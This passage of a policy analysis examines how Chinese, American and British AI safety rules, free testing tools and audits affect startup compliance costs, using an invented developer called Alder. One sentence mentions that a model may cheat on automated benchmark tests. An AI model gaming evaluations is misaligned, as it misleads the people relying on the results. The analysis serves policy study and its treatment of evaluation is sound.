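The lawyers also found that procedures varied between companies and changed within months, so a startup can meet every published numerical requirement and still not know when it will launch. According to ChinaTalk, citing the Wall Street Journal, companies prepare with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, 10 to 35 times the published minimum. If that is right, companies don't believe the minimum is enough.

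Developers have said little about this in public, and a company that needs the regulator's approval has an obvious reason not to complain. The next best sources are their lawyers and consultants, who earn more if the process seems difficult. One consultant told the supposed students that they could try it themselves, but that some industries need more than 500 pages of documents. The consultants' main selling point was knowing the common reasons for rejection, which the regulator hasn't published.

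Personal help also seems to matter. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing cut the average filing time from four months to two by guiding companies one-on-one. This 50% fall is larger than the 40% fall that followed published guidance for medical devices. However, the officials were describing their own success, and practice may explain part of the fall, since they and the companies had two years of it by then. Still, if guidance deserves even half the credit, it saved a month, or $20,000 for the startup that spends $20,000 a month, which the published test alone had not done.

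### What the growing count can't settle

In late 2026 the regulator was approving services faster than ever. The table combines the regulator's totals from several reports. The figures for the end of 2024 are the end-of-2025 totals minus the 2025 additions given in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
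|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 190 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The mid-year totals are from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest totals are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

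These numbers rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that the filing has closed the market to all but a few companies. But they can't show that the published test helped, because the list began in April 2024, after the test was published, and there is no earlier count to compare it with.

The second version of the test doesn't allow a clean comparison either. New filings fell from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 240 in the next six months, after the national standard took effect, then recovered to 257 in the following four months. Companies might have hurried to file before the new standard, or the dip might have been unrelated to it.

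Other causes could explain most of the growth. Qian finds a surge in new deployments about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a surge in new models about six months after the release. City rewards also encourage companies to file models they might not otherwise have filed. Local governments cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation, which gives them a reason to keep paying the rewards.

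The count also doesn't separate small firms from large ones. Most of the filers are private companies, but they include Alibaba, Tesla and a large tutoring company. Mercedes-Benz has filed a voice assistant that uses a model from Douyin, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The older algorithm register suggests wider participation, though its filing is the easier of the two. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools there in April 2025, from about 2,353 companies, few of which can be very large.

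The government publishes only successful filings, so its figures omit firms that gave up. They also omit any firms that avoided the review by selling to businesses or launching abroad first, which Bit Wise considers possible. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in that half-year. Over the same period, the official totals grew by 240 filings and 163 registrations, together less than 1% of the number of new companies. Most of these companies probably never planned a public service, and some may be operating without filing. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products by July, though the offences could be anything from a missing filing to banned content.

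Registrations, the lighter route, have risen about ninefold since the end of 2024, compared with fourfold for full filings. In September and October 2026 there were 224 new registrations and 133 new filings. Some of that growth must reflect general demand for applications. But it also fits the idea that more small firms enter when the regulator asks less of them, which is a simpler explanation than better guidance.

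## Free government tests and guidance in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments also publish tests and guidance for AI developers, but using them is voluntary. A startup in either country can download the material, use the parts it needs and release its model without government approval, whereas a Chinese startup can look up the pass mark for its chatbot but must then wait for officials to approve it. Because American and British startups usually face no such wait, the published material can at most save them work and reduce their uncertainty.

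### What a small developer can download

Most of the American material comes from NIST, the federal standards agency. Its best-known publication, the AI Risk Management Framework, sets out a general four-part method: deciding who is responsible, working out what could go wrong, measuring those risks and dealing with them. A companion document applies the method to generative AI and lists 12 risks. In January, NIST (2026) still listed the framework among its resources, along with Dioptra, its software for testing AI systems.

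NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to what frontier laws require because it covers models that someone could use for weapons or cyberattacks. It is a second draft, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no later step.

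The office that wrote the draft was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Federal agencies have begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

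Britain's main contribution is Inspect, free test software from the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. A developer gives Inspect a set of questions or tasks, connects a model and chooses a scoring method. Inspect runs the tests, records what the model did and adds up the scores. It can also let a model use tools inside a sealed-off computer, which is important for testing hacking skills. A companion library contains ready-made tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has switched to Inspect from its own software, so a startup can use the same tool as professional evaluators.

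| Material | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Final |
| Generative AI companion | July 2024 | Final |
| Inspect | May 2024 | Open source, with regular updates |
| Guidance on misuse risk | January 2025 | Second draft |
| Guidance on automated benchmark tests | January 2026 | First draft, comments closed in March |
| Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | October 2026 | Published |
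| Guidance on measuring uplift | November 2026 | First draft, comments open until February 2027 |

"Uplift" means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a pathogen.

Nobody seems to have counted how many small firms use these free tests and guidance. Download figures wouldn't show this, because they could include students and large companies such as Google. A 2026 report published by NIST outlines a way to evaluate whether AI standards promote innovation and competition, among other goals, but gives no results.

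### One developer's safety assessment

Alder, the invented company that trained a model with 3×10^25 operations for about $30 million, has no duties under the three state laws. But it wants to sell in Europe, and its larger customers ask about safety, so it decides to do a basic assessment before release.

Alder starts by listing the dangers. Two engineers can take the list from the generative AI companion and the misuse draft, probably in a few days.

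Alder then has to decide what result would stop the release. Official material helps much less with this, because NIST explains how to measure a risk but, unlike the Chinese test, doesn't set a pass mark. Alder can use limits from the safety frameworks that large developers publish.

The automated tests come next. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST says such tests may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, as most startups are. Alder runs them with Inspect and pays for the compute. An engineer also has to read some of the transcripts, because the questions may have been in the model's training data or the model may have found a way to cheat.

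Even if the model does well on public biology questions, Alder won't know whether an untrained person could use it to make a pathogen. That requires an uplift study, in which one group attempts a harmless stand-in task with the model and another attempts it with only the internet. If 20% succeed without the model and 40% with it, Alder needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on draft guidance for such evaluations, but Alder would still need to recruit the 160 participants and find biologists to design the task and grade the results.

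| Step | What Alder gets free | What it still has to find or pay for |
|---|---|---|
| List the dangers | Risk categories | Staff to judge which ones apply |
| Set a limit for release | Other developers' published limits | The decision, and responsibility for it |
| Run automated tests | Inspect and ready-made tests | Compute, and an engineer to check the results |
| Measure uplift | A draft method | Participants, biologists and sensitive test material |
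| Try to break the safeguards | General advice | Expert testers |
| Write the report | A structure and statistical advice | Staff time |
| Protect the weights | Security guidance | Security staff and equipment |

The free material covers the cheaper part of most steps. No published figure shows how much it saves, but The Future Society's estimate for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gives a rough upper limit on the paperwork savings. Documentation and quality management made up €360,000 of the €981,000 total. Free templates can't replace all of that work, and even if they did, a developer would still pay €621,000 for internal and outside tests. Inspect would reduce the cost of the internal tests by an unknown amount.

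Application firms can also use the government's test results. The American centre has published assessments of several Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A five-person startup that wants to build on one of these models can read the assessment instead of running its own tests.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Following voluntary guidance gives a startup little legal protection unless a law refers to it. SB 53 does so loosely, by requiring large developers to explain how they take account of recognised standards. Wharton's *SB 53* gives as examples the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but a company that follows either isn't presumed to comply with the law.

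SB 53 has a stronger provision for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rule. A developer that follows the federal version then meets the state's requirement. This could help smaller frontier developers, since they have to report incidents too. However, the federal material so far mostly covers preparing for incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed new resources for model developers as future work.

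Two other states went further by offering a legal defence. The Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets a company avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially follows the latest version of NIST's generative AI companion or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 law, as originally passed, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

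Both defences are of limited use to a startup. The Texas law mostly bans intentional wrongdoing, such as building a system to discriminate, so an honest company has little to defend itself against. Colorado's legislature postponed its law from February to June 2026 to reconsider it, and Congress could still override it, so a startup should check the current text before spending money to qualify for the defence. Both laws also mainly govern how companies use AI, so they matter more to application firms than to Alder.

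Startups that sell in several countries face a similar problem. The American centre belongs to a network of government bodies with members from Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, among others. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced the practices the network agreed on. Shared methods make it easier to reuse a test. A small exporter would save much more if regulators accepted results from other countries, but shared methods don't oblige them to.

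### Guidance goes out of date

AI changes faster than agencies finish documents. The misuse guidance has been a draft since July 2024, and developers have released several generations of models in that time. A small budget is part of the reason. IFP, an American think tank, put the American centre's budget at $15 million and estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work the government had given it. IFP was lobbying for more funding, so its estimate may be too high, but the centre's budget is still only half of what Alder spent on one training run.

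Helping small developers comply isn't an obvious priority for the centre either. In March, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as the spread of AI through the economy, secure deployment of AI, the international environment, competition with China and protecting American AI.

General methods last longer than specific tests, though. The four parts of the 2023 framework still make sense for a model released this month, while a set of test questions can become too easy within a year. Software is also easier to keep up to date than a document, because its maintainers can add a new test without a consultation. The Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's document, which keeps the defence current but means a startup has to follow every revision, including any made for political reasons. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity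 from the framework.

### Tests that governments keep secret

The tests that matter most to a frontier developer are the ones a government is least likely to release. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that could help someone make one. Publishing the questions also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not, which invalidates the results.

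A June 2026 executive order directed American security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term with no public definition. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

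This secrecy is harder on newcomers. A large developer that works with the agencies regularly will learn roughly what they look for, while a startup can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered. The scheme is voluntary, but a startup that wants government customers may feel it has to take part. If the 30 days delayed its release, the delay would cost it up to $5 million at the spending rate in the entry example. The order also sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so a small security company that needs early access to a new model doesn't know how to qualify.

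A government can publish the rules for its tests while keeping the test questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, and that independent federally funded research centres assess the standards, because the director of the National Security Agency currently both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money.

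A government can also run the secret tests itself, at no charge to the developer. The American centre offers voluntary agreements for unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks. An agreement would give Alder sensitive test material and people who know how to use it, the two things it is least able to buy. But with $15 million a year, the centre can't test models from every developer that asks, and it will start with the most capable ones. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation may be easier to expand. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a way to grade models' performance in selected areas on exclusive data. A startup could use a good score to win customers, although the score would measure performance rather than safety.

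### Who writes the first version

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' body, excludes the compute used to train "teacher" models in its guide to counting training compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 8×10^25 operations, keeps it private, and uses its answers to train a second model with 3×10^25. The project's total of 1.1×10^26 operations is above the American threshold, but under the Forum's method the second model counts as only 3×10^25.

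Casper and colleagues object to this and to several other exclusions, such as discarded branches of a training run. A startup can also use the loophole by training on another company's model, but only a company that can afford a large private teacher model gets the full benefit.

Like the Forum, Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind open models that a developer gets for free, which matters a lot to startups. A startup that uses 10^24 operations to improve an open model trained with 2×10^26 would count only its own 10^24. Casper and colleagues would make an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for example within the previous six months, so that a company can't avoid the threshold by publishing a half-finished model and then completing it. They would also let developers exclude compute used only to reduce risks to society, so a small firm near the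 threshold wouldn't cross it by running more safety tests.

An industry guide need not settle a subject if a government then invites everyone to comment. NIST accepts comments by email in any form, so a startup can respond in an afternoon, whereas a seat on a European standards committee can take years. Comments can also change the text. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations for the misuse guidance. Meta and IBM launched the Alliance, however, so this is better evidence that open-model developers can influence NIST than that small developers can. NIST also based its benchmark guidance on work with leading American AI organisations and doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders can't easily see whose advice it took.

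### Publicly funded computing

Governments could also lower costs by providing compute. SB 53 revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in California's vetoed bill. A group of experts is to design it and report to the legislature by January 2027, but even this planning depends on the legislature funding it.

A public cluster would do little to help a startup train a frontier model. If CalCompute had 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, they would provide 8.76 million chip-hours in a year, worth about $17.5 million at $2 an hour. That is not enough for two training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and is less than 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

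Safety tests are a much better use of the cluster. A startup that needed 5,000 chip-hours to test a model would save $10,000 and use less than 0.1% of the cluster's annual capacity. The cluster could serve a hundred such startups and still leave over 90% of its capacity for researchers. But compute is one of the cheaper parts of a safety assessment, so each firm would save little, and free access to expert testers would help more.

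### Letting AI do the compliance work

If AI could do most of the testing and paperwork, the fixed cost of complying with a safety rule would fall for every firm, and small firms would gain most relative to their size. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, propose an "automatability trigger" in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. A legislature would pass a rule now, but the duties would start only once a tool could do the work cheaply.

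Their example is a bill against exporting the weights of dangerous models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in compute and that either raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or cut the cost by half, compared with using the internet alone. Testing for this now depends heavily on human experts, which O'Keefe and Frazier think could be "manageable for a large firm but prohibitive for a smaller firm". The bill would therefore take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found an automated test that

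- wrongly flags at most 1% of safe models and misses at most 1% of dangerous ones
- is available to every covered firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are only illustrative, but $10,000 is about 1% of the amount The Future Society's estimate implies for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Unlike an exemption based on compute or revenue, this trigger would determine how much firms pay for compliance as well as which firms pay.

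The accuracy condition would be very hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss. Nobody has 300 such models, and confirming that each one is dangerous could take a study like the one Alder can't afford. Developers could create many variants of a few models, but a test that catches one variant will probably catch the next, so 300 variants would be weaker evidence than 300 separately developed models. Unless the Secretary accepts weaker evidence, the law may never take effect.

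False alarms also matter, because a startup whose model is wrongly flagged still needs the human experts. If one covered model in 200 is dangerous, a test that wrongly flags 1% of safe models will flag about two safe models for each dangerous one it catches.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could make regulation arrive too late if dangerous abilities develop before the tools to test for them. This is a strong objection to using triggers for catastrophic risks. For paperwork, such as drafting a transparency report or tracking changes in the law, a late start does much less harm and the technology is much closer to being ready.

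Some compliance burdens would remain however good AI tools became. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, replace the human participants some tests need, or shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as a six-month delay before a developer may release its weights. But much of the delay in medical device approval came from companies and officials negotiating over what evidence to collect. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's own AI could almost instantly tell a company what evidence it needs, without showing the company's secrets to human officials. That might save a startup more than automated paperwork would.

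They also suggest that a firm using an approved tool properly could be presumed to comply, much like a firm that follows a European harmonised standard. Approval should probably wait until several vendors offer such a tool, because if only one large AI company sold it, startups would have to pay that competitor to enter the market.

Marino and Lane propose software that would continuously check an AI system against the law and fix any violations it found. They expect cheaper compliance to remove a barrier to entry, but they don't measure this. Their checker would need complete and current information about the system, including training data that came from other companies. Verifying this information without seeing it is an open research problem. The problem would affect application firms most, because they build on models whose training they know little about.

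### What outside audits would add

Alder did its whole assessment itself, so a hospital that doesn't know Alder has little reason to trust the report, even if Alder used the same software as the British government. Paying for an outside audit could fix this.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts interview staff and see confidential material, such as training processes, governance records and the model's internals. The experts would examine the whole company, because tests of a public product wouldn't reveal weak security or a dangerous model used only internally. Such audits would cover companies like Birch, the invented laboratory with billions in funding and few customers.

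The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and look at risks across the company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, but the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general meet the first level and that the most advanced reach the second soon.

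This gradation would burden newcomers less than a single standard, but the proposal would still cover many of them. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the best, and their definition has no exemption for low revenue. They also want an audit's findings to lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them. A startup that updates its model every few weeks would need some form of continuous monitoring, or its certificate would soon be out of date.

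The Future Society estimated that outside tests of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost about €138,000, and an audit of a whole company would presumably cost more. Auditors are also scarce, so Brundage and colleagues want to accredit more of them and create a body to supervise them under government-approved standards. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These measures would protect the value of a startup's certificate, since a customer such as a hospital has no reason to trust an audit that any company can buy. But if audits become compulsory before there are enough auditors, a startup could wait months for one, and the delay would cost it much more than the audit itself.
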